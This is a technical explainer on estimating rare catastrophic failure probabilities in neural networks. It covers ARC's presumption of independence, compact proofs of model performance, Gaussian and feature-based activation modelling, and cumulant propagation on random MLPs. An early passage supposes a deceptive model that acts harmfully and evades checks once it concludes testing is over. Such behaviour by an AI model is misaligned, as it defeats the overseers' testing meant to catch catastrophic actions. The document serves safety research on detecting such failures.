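The measurements would barely reveal the common cause. It raises the rate of each condition from $10^{-6}$ to $1.001 \times 10^{-6}$, and measuring a rate that precisely would take about a trillion runs. A tester could instead collect inputs on which the first condition holds and check the other two. They hold on about one such input in a thousand, but finding a thousand such inputs takes a billion runs, as many as it takes to see a failure directly. Since sampling can't test the independence assumption efficiently, someone has to find the common cause in the network itself.

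A puzzle that Wu credits to Mark Xu shows how far off an estimate can be when it assumes independence, even if the problem is fully specified. In a valid Sudoku grid, every row, every column and every $3 \times 3$ box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Each of these 27 conditions holds in a randomly filled grid with probability about one in a thousand. If they were independent, the expected number of valid grids would be 0.00003, but the true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

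Better arguments bring the estimate much closer to the true count. If we start from grids whose boxes are already valid, and treat only the rows and columns as independent, the estimate rises to about 15,000. When three boxes side by side are valid and two of the rows through them are valid, the third row must be valid too. The same holds for columns, so six of the remaining 18 conditions follow from the other 12. Leaving those six out raises the estimate to about $3 \times 10^{19}$, which is too low by a factor of roughly 200 instead of $10^{26}$. But we can tell when an argument is missing here because we know the true number of Sudoku grids.

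An estimate that is accurate for typical behaviour can also be wrong about the tail. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. If we treat the balls as independent, we estimate that each soon has an almost even chance of being on either half, and that the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. Very rarely, though, all the balls start moving almost parallel to the dividing line, far enough apart that they never collide, and they stay on the left. The chance of this after time $t$ shrinks only like $1/t^{15}$, so it eventually accounts for most of the bias. We miss this case when we assume independence, because we then treat each pair of balls as having a fresh chance to collide at every moment.

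A deceptive model could easily contain such a common cause. Suppose a catastrophe requires a plan that is harmful, works, and gets past a check. These three conditions may be largely unrelated in a benign model, but a deceptive model could meet all three once it concluded that the test was over. Independence is therefore a reasonable default for the benign model but a very bad one for the deceptive model, and the estimator can distinguish the two only if it is given an argument that identifies the shared cause.

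### Why not prove a bound?

A proof would remove this danger but would usually establish very little. The three one-in-a-million rates alone imply only that $p$ lies between 0 and $10^{-6}$. Proving that $p$ is close to $10^{-18}$ would require ruling out every possible common cause.

Proving that something lacks structure is notoriously hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the digits of $\pi$ as an example. People expect a tenth of them to be zeros, because there is no apparent reason for any digit to be more common than another, but nobody has proved it.

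A short proof about a neural network has to simplify the network and then allow for the resulting errors combining in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 10,000 errors, each of size at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case they add up to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$. If their signs are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about $100\,\varepsilon$ or less. The worst-case bound is then about 100 times too large, and the bound for the next layer starts from that inflated figure. If every layer added another factor of 100, the bound after ten layers would be $10^{20}$ times too large.

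Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how much of a very small network's accuracy can be proved. With funding from ARC, they trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The team found that the models put about 3.4 times as much weight on a number as on the next smaller one, then copied the numbers with the most weight. They used this understanding to build 102 proof strategies, each giving a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

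| Proof strategy | How it works | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and extends the result to the rest | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also assumes the worst about numbers well below the largest | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses about four million times less compute than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof cuts compute by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Without one algebraic trick for combining terms, the sub-cubic guarantee drops to 34.9%.

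Gross and colleagues also had trouble bounding how errors accumulate. The table of weights that determines which numbers the model attends to follows one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, but the network stores this table as a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for the remaining errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They found this within a single layer and did not test deeper networks, but they suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up across layers.

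Their results do support the idea that understanding a network makes it easier to reason about. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate simplification gave tighter guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation of a network, whatever its source.

But even the cubic proof is far too loose for rare failures. It guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%, which allows an error rate of 4.69%, about 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. A proof that a failure probability is below $10^{-9}$ could lose at most a billionth across all its approximations. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic ones, and the Alignment Research Center considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run.

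Gabriel Wu made a heuristic estimate for the same kind of model while visiting ARC. He roughly followed the cubic proof but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and according to ARC his results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. This is encouraging, but a few thousand test runs could have measured the accuracy just as well.

A best guess can err in the dangerous direction. A heuristic estimate of $p$ can be too low by any factor, and the error cannot be detected from the estimate alone. A proven upper limit is never too low, though it may be too high to be useful. ARC hopes to make its estimates robust by searching a network for structure so thoroughly that it misses no important connection. In 2024 it had only tentative ideas for making that standard precise, including a method of scoring explanations called surprise accounting.

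## Modelling activations layer by layer

For the twin primes and the Sudoku grids, a person chose which conditions to treat as independent. A neural network has too many quantities for anyone to do this by hand. In its tail-risk post, the Alignment Research Center therefore suggests a fixed procedure that models each layer's activations with a simple probability distribution, calculated from the previous layer's distribution.

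### The recipe

If the catastrophe detector $C$ is also a neural network, we can attach it to the output of $M$. This gives one longer network that takes an input $x$ and returns the detector's verdict. We write this network as a chain of steps $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_{n-1}$, each typically a matrix multiplication followed by a simple non-linear function:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i), \qquad x_n = C(M(x)).$$

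When $x$ is a random input from $D$, the activations $x_i$ of every layer are random too, and $p$ is the chance that $x_n = 1$. The exact distribution of $x_i$ soon becomes too complicated to write down, so we choose a family of simpler distributions for each layer and proceed as follows:

1. Let $P_0$ be $D$, or the closest member of the family if $D$ does not belong to it.
2. Given $P_i$, work out what $f_i$ does to it, and let $P_{i+1}$ be the member of the next family that fits the result best.
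3. Continue to the last layer, and read off the probability that $P_n$ gives to 1.

Wu calls methods of this type deduction-projection estimators. The deduction calculates exactly what a step does to a distribution, and the projection replaces the result with something simpler. Without the projections, the final answer would be exact.

The choice of family of distributions matters a great deal. If the family contains only distributions over a finite list of inputs, every step is exact, but the procedure amounts to running the model on each listed input, and it returns zero if none of them fails. To improve on this, the family has to spread probability over unlisted inputs.

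### Matching a Gaussian

The simplest useful choice is a multivariate Gaussian, which has a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair. ARC measures the quality of fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. By this measure, the best Gaussian approximation to any distribution is the one with the same mean and covariance. The method therefore calculates the mean and covariance after each step and discards all other information about the distribution. This is the covariance propagation that Christiano and colleagues described in 2022, applied to a neural network.

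Matrix multiplication causes no difficulty. If $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then $Ax+b$ has mean $A\mu+b$ and covariance $A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}$, and a Gaussian stays Gaussian. The approximation enters at the non-linear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's value before the ReLU is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its mean afterwards is

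$$\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is the probability that it falls below a given value.

The covariance between two neurons after the ReLU is harder to calculate. Wu suggests either computing a two-dimensional integral numerically, or applying the ReLU to one neuron at a time and fitting a new Gaussian after each step. The second option needs only simple formulas but makes many more approximations. Engineers who study how input noise affects a network's output have worked on the same problem. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives the covariance as an infinite series. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) replaces the series with exact formulas for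 several common non-linear functions, including the ReLU.

Setting all the covariances to zero avoids this work, and many earlier methods did so, but it can make the estimate badly wrong. Kuang and Lin show this with an example in which a standard normal input is copied to $m$ neurons and the output is their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the copies as independent gives a variance of $1/m$. With a hundred copies, the output exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, but the estimated probability is below $10^{-23}$.

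Keeping the covariances takes more computation. For a layer of $n$ neurons, updating the covariance matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, while one run of the model takes about $n^2$. A single pass of the Gaussian method therefore takes roughly as much computation as $n$ sampled runs. This is far fewer than the billions of runs that sampling needs for a rare failure, but the saving is useful only if the Gaussian gives a sensible estimate for rare failures.

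### How a good fit can miss the tail

A single neuron shows that it may not. Let $z$ be a standard normal variable. The mean of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $\varphi(0) = 0.399$. Its average square is 1/2, since the ReLU keeps only the positive half of the distribution of $z$, so its variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$ and its standard deviation is 0.584. The Gaussian method replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with a Gaussian that has the same mean and standard deviation.

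| Threshold | True chance of exceeding it | Chance under the fitted Gaussian | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.152 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.0031 | 7 |
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 320 |
| 4 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 92,000 |
| 6 | $9.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-22}$ | 2 trillion |

The estimate is good at a threshold of 1 but far too low at 4. The ReLU leaves positive values unchanged, so large outputs are exactly as common as large values of $z$, which has a standard deviation of 1. But half of all outputs are zero, which reduces the overall standard deviation to 0.584. The fitted Gaussian uses this smaller standard deviation everywhere, so it places 4 more than six standard deviations above the mean.

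In a network, the next layer usually adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many independent quantities is close to Gaussian. Wright and colleagues mention this as a loose justification for the Gaussian assumption. Summing does make the approximation more accurate, though less so in the tail than in the middle. The Gaussian underestimates the chance of a value six standard deviations above the mean by a factor of about 48,000 for one ReLU output, and about 50 for the average of a hundred independent ones. If the outputs have a common cause, their sum may not become Gaussian at all.

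Modelling activations as Gaussian can also overestimate risk. Kuang and Lin describe a neuron that outputs 2 if its normally distributed input is positive and 0 otherwise, followed by a second neuron that fires only if it receives more than 3. The second neuron never fires, but the first neuron's output has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian with those values exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time. If firing meant a catastrophe, the method would estimate the risk at about 2.3% when it is actually zero.

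Wu offers $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$, with $x$ standard normal, as a case where covariance propagation should do better than sampling, since the output is almost always zero. But the accuracy of the Gaussian estimate depends on where we read off the probability. Before the ReLU, $x-10$ is exactly Gaussian and exceeds 1 with the correct probability, about $2 \times 10^{-28}$. If we fit another Gaussian after the ReLU, its standard deviation is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$, so a value of 1 is more than two trillion standard deviations away and the estimate is effectively zero. In a deep network, we can't avoid this problem by reading off the probability before the last ReLU, because the earlier ReLUs have already introduced such errors.

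### Tests of the Gaussian method

Published tests show that the method estimates means and covariances well. Wright and colleagues report that it described the outputs of trained networks more accurately than earlier approximations. Kuang and Lin compared their exact version with linearisation, which replaces each layer with a straight-line approximation around the mean. They tested both on 36 networks with random weights, using three input distributions for each. When the inputs varied widely, the median error of linearisation was 340 times larger than that of their version.

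They also tested trained Bayesian neural networks with one hidden layer on eleven regression problems, such as predicting the strength of concrete. The weights of these networks are random too, and the task was to predict how much the output varies as a result. On the two problems they highlight, their formulas were more accurate than the series of Wright and colleagues, even when the series had five terms.

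We can learn little about rare failures from this. Kuang and Lin's main measure of error is the KL divergence from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance. The approximation to $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ would be perfect by that measure, although it is wrong by a factor of 92,000 at a threshold of 4. They also compare their results with the true distribution, but an event with a probability of one in a billion barely affects the distance they use.

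Their theoretical guarantee has a similar gap. They prove that, for smooth non-linear functions and inputs that vary little, halving the spread of the inputs reduces the error by a factor of about 16, compared with 4 for linearisation. But the guarantee covers averages of smooth functions of the output, and a catastrophe detector is not smooth because it jumps from 0 to 1.

The method also doesn't yet apply directly to language models. Their attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others, use a function called softmax, and Kuang and Lin know of no exact formula for applying the method to it. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem in their experiments on small language models by using Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which fits distributions to sampled activations near the output. It did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling. Wu had more success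 with a related estimator on a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. Training the network to increase its estimated accuracy often worked better than using the standard training objective, but the estimator was predicting accuracy on a toy task, not the probability of a rare event.

### Independent linear features

A Gaussian poorly describes a concept that is absent from most inputs and strongly present in a few. Researchers who study the internals of networks often look for such concepts as directions in activation space, called features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection. It learns from sampled activations, so it may never learn the features that matter for a catastrophe if no sample contains one.

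ARC's second version of the recipe tries to find features without samples. It models the activations of a layer as

$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_m v_m + \text{noise},$$

where each $v_j$ is a feature and $a_j$ is its strength. Each strength has its own distribution, which can have any shape, and all the strengths are independent. This is the presumption of independence again, but applied to features that the method has chosen to make it roughly true, and not to individual neurons.

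Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson (2024), in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, work out how to fit such a model to the next layer. They consider steps of the form

$$f(x) = Ax + w\,\psi(\langle Ax, u\rangle),$$

which apply a matrix $A$ and then a non-linear function $\psi$ along a single direction $u$. A variational autoencoder represents the next layer. It consists of a decoder, which turns feature strengths into activations, and an encoder, which guesses the strengths from the activations. Training minimises a loss that is an upper bound on the cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the true activations. Minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL divergence here, because the two differ only by a constant.

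We normally estimate this loss by averaging over samples. Christiano and colleagues show that every part of the loss depends on the activations only through a few projections, such as the component of $x$ along a fixed vector $d$. This component is the sum of the independent contributions $a_j\langle v_j, d\rangle$, plus noise. We can find its distribution by combining the distributions of the contributions one at a time on a grid of possible values, and then apply $\psi$ to the grid. Because a grid point can have a very small probability, such as $10^{-12}$, the calculation can include events too rare to appear in a sample.

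The loss equals that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, up to a constant and a scale factor, if the encoder gives a single answer instead of a distribution and the strengths follow exponential distributions. The penalty on reconstruction errors then comes from the noise, and the penalty on using too many features comes from the exponential distributions.

The grid is computationally feasible only if the encoder uses very few projections for each feature. With 100 values along each axis, the largest grids have a million points if the encoder uses one projection per feature and ten billion if it uses two.

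### A loss that ignores catastrophes

Even if an activation model can represent a rare event, training may not make it do so accurately. The tail-risk post gives the example of a hypothetical "lethality" feature, which is very useful for predicting whether an action is catastrophic but almost useless for predicting typical activations. KL divergence is an average over all inputs, so an error that affects one input in a trillion contributes very little to it.

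Suppose the lethality feature is active with probability $10^{-12}$, but the fitted model gives it a probability of $10^{-18}$. The estimated probability of catastrophe could then be a million times too low, yet this error adds only about $1.3 \times 10^{-11}$ to the KL divergence. If an ordinary feature is active exactly half the time and the model puts its probability at 50.001%, that harmless error adds $2 \times 10^{-10}$, about 16 times as much. A training procedure that can correct only one of these errors will therefore correct the harmless one.

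ARC would like to replace KL divergence with a loss that gives more weight to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but does not know how to define one. Defining it requires knowing which differences matter before working out what the later layers do with them. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of the most important open questions in their work.

The paper lists several other obstacles. Many distributions are not close to a sum of independent features. Each step allows only one non-linear direction, so a layer of 4,000 neurons takes 4,000 steps, and the errors would accumulate to an unacceptable level. The method can fail even when a step changes nothing. If two on-or-off features point in nearly the same direction, the fit that minimises this loss does not reproduce the original distribution. A small cross-entropy at each step also does not imply a small one overall,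 so the method has no useful guarantee over many layers. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how serious these problems would be in a trained network.

### Forgetting how a value was computed

ARC believes the layer-by-layer framework is fundamentally flawed whichever family of distributions we choose. ARC presents it mainly because it is easy to explain and contains the central difficulties.

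Thomas Read, a researcher at ARC, found a two-layer network that shows one of the flaws. Let $h$ be a pseudorandom function, a fixed calculation whose results look like fair coin flips. The first layer takes $x$ and returns the pair $(x, h(x))$. The second layer takes a pair $(x, y)$, computes $h(x)$ again, and returns 1 if the result equals $y$. Since the first layer always sets $y$ to $h(x)$, the network always returns 1.

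A layer-by-layer estimate gets this wrong. After the first layer, a simple distribution cannot express the complicated relationship between $x$ and $h(x)$, so it models $y$ as a coin flip independent of $x$. At the second layer, it models $h(x)$ as another independent coin flip. Two such flips agree half the time, so the estimated probability is 0.5, while the true probability is 1. For a failure that requires 40 such comparisons to succeed, the estimate would be $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion, although the failure is certain.

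Tracking covariances does not help. The network carries $x$ forward to the second layer, but the covariance between $x$ and a pseudorandom function of $x$ is practically zero. The method approximates at each layer and assumes the errors are unrelated, but here both errors come from the same function.

ARC hopes that an estimator could detect that both layers compute $h$. It could then treat $h(x)$ as a single coin flip that appears twice, giving the correct result that the two values always agree. To do this, it would have to model the activations of all the layers together.

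### Consistent and inconsistent activations

One difficulty with modelling all the layers together is that a simplified distribution may give some probability to inconsistent sets of activations, meaning full sets that no input to the network would produce.

Suppose a network computes some value twice and does something catastrophic if the results differ, which never happens in a real run. If the model of the activations doesn't capture the fact that the two results are always equal, it assigns a positive probability to their differing. The resulting estimate of the probability of catastrophe may then have nothing to do with the network's behaviour.

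Suppose instead that we allow only consistent sets. Each set then comes from some input, so the model of the activations corresponds to a distribution of inputs, and the estimate is the exact failure rate on that distribution. This requirement is too strict, as an example from Eric Neyman shows. A function $f$ on $N$ inputs has a 50% chance of always returning 0 and a 50% chance of returning 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability that $f$ returns 1 on a random input is $1/(2N)$, or about $4 \times 10^{-31}$ for $2^{100}$ inputs. But an exact failure rate can be above zero only if a failing input exists, and we cannot tell whether one does. The estimator therefore generally has to return zero, so it has the same main weakness as sampling.

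ARC tentatively proposes dropping the requirement that the estimate come from a probability distribution. An estimator could instead keep a list of summary numbers, such as means, covariances and higher moments, and calculate $p$ from those. Some lists don't match any distribution. For example, three variables with variance 1 can't all have a correlation of $-0.9$ with each other, because their sum would have a variance of $3 - 5.4 = -2.4$. ARC would accept such a list as long as the estimator had not detected a specific contradiction in it. It compares this to the sum-of-squares algorithm, an optimisation method that uses lists of moments that pass a limited set of checks but may not match any distribution.

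This would allow an answer like $1/(2N)$, but the estimator would still have to detect that two layers compute the same $h$. Cumulant propagation, which ARC later tested on wide random networks, already works with a list of summary numbers. Wu notes that once it tracks more than means and covariances, we can no longer think of it as fitting a simpler distribution at each layer.

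## Wide random networks, where deduction beats sampling

Wu and colleagues analysed cumulant propagation on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. If such a network is wide and has few layers, the method estimates its average output much more accurately than naive sampling does with the same computation.

### One network, many inputs

An MLP with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$ multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function $\phi$ to every entry, and does this $L$ times before a final multiplication:

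$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(1)}x\big) \cdots\big).$$

The weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The inputs are standard normal, and the task is to estimate each output's average over the inputs.

Although the weights are random, the algorithm receives their actual values and has to give the answer for that one network. Most theory about wide random networks instead averages over the weights for a fixed input. That average would not help here, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, which makes the average output zero. In a single network with one hidden layer, an output with a mean square of 1 typically has a mean of about 0.56 or $-0.56$, and the algorithm has to determine the sign.

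### How cumulants pass through a layer

A cumulant of order $r$ measures how $r$ quantities vary together beyond what their lower-order relationships explain. Those of order one are means, and those of order two are variances and covariances. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three deviations from the mean, like the three-way term in the three-clause formula. At order four, we also have to subtract what the covariances already explain. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the deviations of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ from their means, then

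$$\kappa(A,B,C,D) = \mathbb{E}[abcd] - \mathbb{E}[ab]\,\mathbb{E}[cd] - \mathbb{E}[ac]\,\mathbb{E}[bd] - \mathbb{E}[ad]\,\mathbb{E}[bc].$$

A Gaussian's cumulants of order three and above are all zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. It starts from the input, where every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.

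As in the Gaussian method, matrix multiplication is exact and the approximation comes from the non-linear function. If $Z = WX$, then

$$\kappa(Z_i, Z_j, Z_k) = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa(X_a, X_b, X_c),$$

and the other orders follow the same pattern. Applying the matrix to one index at a time takes on the order of $n^{r+1}$ operations for order $r$, which is why high orders are expensive.

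The algorithm rewrites the non-linear function as a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when the input is Gaussian. For the ReLU and a standard normal input $z$, the expansion begins

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2-1) - 0.017\,(z^4 - 6z^2 + 3) + \dots$$

Wu and colleagues derive a formula that expresses the cumulants after $\phi$ in terms of these coefficients and the cumulants before it. For the mean of one neuron, it gives

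$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)] = \hat\phi_0 + \frac{\hat\phi_3}{6}\,\kappa_3 + \frac{\hat\phi_4}{24}\,\kappa_4 + \dots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ are the neuron's own third and fourth cumulants. If $Z$ has variance 1, $\hat\phi_k$ is the coefficient of the degree-$k$ polynomial multiplied by $k!$. The leading term is the Gaussian estimate, and the others correct it for the neuron's departure from a Gaussian. The full formula has infinitely many terms, so the algorithm has to drop most of them.

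### Why repeated neurons need special treatment

Which terms are safe to drop depends on whether the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. Take two jointly Gaussian neurons with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Their covariance after the ReLU is

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \dots$$

In a random network, two different neurons typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/16 at width 256. Keeping only the leading term then gives a covariance of 0.0156, which is about 2% too low, and the error shrinks as the network gets wider. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, for which $\rho = 1$. The leading term gives 0.25 for this variance, which is 27% below the true value of 0.341 at any width.

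These errors also don't cancel in the next layer, even with more neurons, because they all have the same sign. A neuron there would have a variance of about 0.68, but the estimate would be 0.50. If its mean is zero before the ReLU, its mean afterwards would be 0.33, but the estimate would be 0.28.

Wu and colleagues avoid this with power cumulants, which are cumulants of powers of the neurons' outputs, with each neuron appearing at most once. For example, the variance of a single neuron's output is $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]^2$, and for the ReLU both averages have exact formulas when $Z$ is Gaussian. The expansion then only has to handle the relationships between different neurons, which are weak.

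The algorithm needs one more quantity when $K$ is odd. In a random network, the square of a typical cumulant of order $r$ shrinks like $n^{1-r}$, so ignoring cumulants above order $K$ should leave a squared error of about $n^{-K}$. But if every neuron in a cumulant appears an even number of times, as in $\kappa(Z_i,Z_i,Z_j,Z_j)$, its square shrinks only like $n^{2-r}$. With $K=3$, ignoring the fourth-order cumulants of this kind would leave a squared error of order $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n^3$. The next layer's random weights mix all the neurons together, so the algorithm needs only the sum of these cumulants over all pairs, a single number called the full trace. For $K=1$, the full trace is the sum of the neurons' variances.

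To check that both changes were necessary, Wu and colleagues removed them and ran the algorithm on networks with 4 hidden layers. As their analysis predicted, the error no longer fell as the width increased, and the algorithm performed worse than sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

The table compares how running time and error scale with width for a fixed number of layers, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the error of sampling for the same running time, counting one run of the network as $n^2$ operations. The factorised version stores the highest-order cumulants in compressed form, which reduces the running time by a factor of $n$ when $K$ is 3 or more and does not change the answer.

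| Version | What it tracks | Operations | Mean squared error | Error of equally expensive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | Means, total variance | $n^2$ | $1/n$ | 1 |
| $K=2$ | Means, covariances | $n^3$ | $1/n^2$ | $1/n$ |
| $K=3$, basic | Third-order cumulants and a fourth-order trace as well | $n^4$ | $1/n^3$ | $1/n^2$ |
| $K=3$, factorised | The same | $n^3$ | $1/n^3$ | $1/n$ |

The theorems cover every error tolerance, including those between the errors given by consecutive values of $K$. Sampling achieves a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs, or $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm achieves the same error in the same time, up to a constant. If $K is the smallest whole number with $n^{-K} \le \varepsilon^2$, then $n^{K-1}$ is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm's $n^{K+1}$ operations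 are fewer than $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, the factorised version needs only $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations, which is a factor of $n$ fewer than sampling.

The guarantee applies only when the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows, the tolerance does not shrink faster than every power of $1/n$, and the non-linear functions are polynomials. The last condition excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend the proofs to it. The guarantee bounds only the average error over random weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger.

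Depth is the main practical limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, and their measurements roughly agree with this for deeper networks. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 8 at $K=3$ and by 16 at $K=4$, while sampling error does not increase with depth.

### Tests on ReLU networks

The experiments used ReLU networks of width 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, and values of $K$ from 1 to 4. To get the true averages, Wu and colleagues ran each network on $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion) random inputs. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations and averaged the errors over five random seeds.

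| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Factorised versions compared with naive sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times more accurate |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times more accurate |
| 8 | Less accurate once $K$ reaches 4 |

Here "more accurate" means a smaller mean squared error for the same number of operations, so sampling would need a thousand times as many runs to match a thousandfold gain. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on naive sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. The results were similar for two other common non-linear functions, GELU and tanh.

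The constants left out of the theorems matter at these sizes. At small widths, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. The factorised version also loses its advantage as networks get deeper, because its operation count grows with the square of the number of layers. Based on the leading terms, it starts to need more operations than the basic version at about 27 layers when the width is 256 and $K=3$.

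The algorithms also generally did worse in running time on modern graphics processors than their operation counts suggest, though they still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. Most of the time went on a small share of the operations, which ran inefficiently in Python. The code also repeats work that the counts leave out and that a version written for symmetric arrays would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect better code to close most of this gap, but they have not written it.

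### Estimating rare events

To test the method on low probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. The networks had width 256, with three ReLU layers before the threshold. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results into seven ranges of probability, each spanning a factor of ten.

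The factorised algorithm with $K=3$ cost about as much as $N = 5{,}695$ sampled runs. Wu and colleagues compared it with four alternatives:

- Naive sampling counts how often the threshold is exceeded.
- Gaussian extrapolation uses samples to estimate the mean and variance just before the threshold, and reads the probability from a Gaussian.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from samples, and applies the Hermite expansion only at the threshold.
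- The last alternative always answers zero, so its relative error is always 100%.

With $N = 5{,}695$ runs, naive sampling is less accurate than answering zero at probabilities below about $1/N$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. At a probability of around $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, a hundred times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. The error of naive sampling there is about 1,000%, and reducing it to 30% would take about six million runs. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than all four alternatives until the probability fell to around $2 \times 10^{-8}$, nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$. At lower probabilities, no method did much better than answering zero.

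For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant extrapolation came second, followed by Gaussian extrapolation, an estimate of zero, and naive sampling. This order suggests that the third cumulant is useful in the tail, and that propagation estimates it more accurately than sampling. Gaussian extrapolation performed about the same whether its mean and variance came from samples or from propagation, so most of its error came from assuming a Gaussian.

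The gamma distribution in the table shows why the third cumulant helps and why it eventually stops helping. Its skewness is 0.1, meaning its third cumulant is 0.1 times the cube of its standard deviation. On a graph, it would be hard to tell from a Gaussian.

| Standard deviations above the mean | True probability | Gaussian estimate | Estimate with the third cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $2.0 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
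| 5 | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 7 | $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | $8.6 \times 10^{-12}$ |

At five standard deviations, the correction reduces the error from a factor of about 6 to a factor of about 2. At seven, the corrected estimate is still 14 times too low. If the skewness were $-0.1$, the corrected estimate at five standard deviations would be negative.

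The test leaves out importance sampling. The probabilities it covers are also much larger than those that matter for deceptive models, which were $10^{-12}$ or below in earlier examples.

### What the random weights contribute

Cumulant propagation works here because neurons in a random network tend not to have complicated statistical relationships. Each neuron adds up many outputs from the previous layer with unrelated weights, so by the central limit theorem its value before the ReLU is close to Gaussian. The output of a ReLU with a standard normal input has a skewness of 1.64. If a neuron combines 256 independent outputs of this kind with random weights, the skewness of the sum is typically about 0.025.

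Training can undo this, because a trained neuron may put nearly all its weight on a single neuron in the previous layer, and its skewness then stays at 1.64 however wide the network is. Training could also create a dependence that doesn't appear in any low-order cumulant. Suppose 20 features are each active half the time, but the number of active features is always even. Any 19 of them behave like independent coin flips, so the rule doesn't affect any cumulant below order 20. An estimator that tracks only lower orders would put the probability of an odd number at one half, when it is actually zero. Tracking order 20 with the basic algorithm would take about $10^{50}$ operations at width 256.

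The theorems do not exclude such networks, but these are so rare among networks with random weights that they barely affect the average error. Training selects weights for what they do, so it may well produce one of these rare cases. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work even for a network with one very wide hidden layer if only the final weights are trained, because the largest cumulants may then be of high order.

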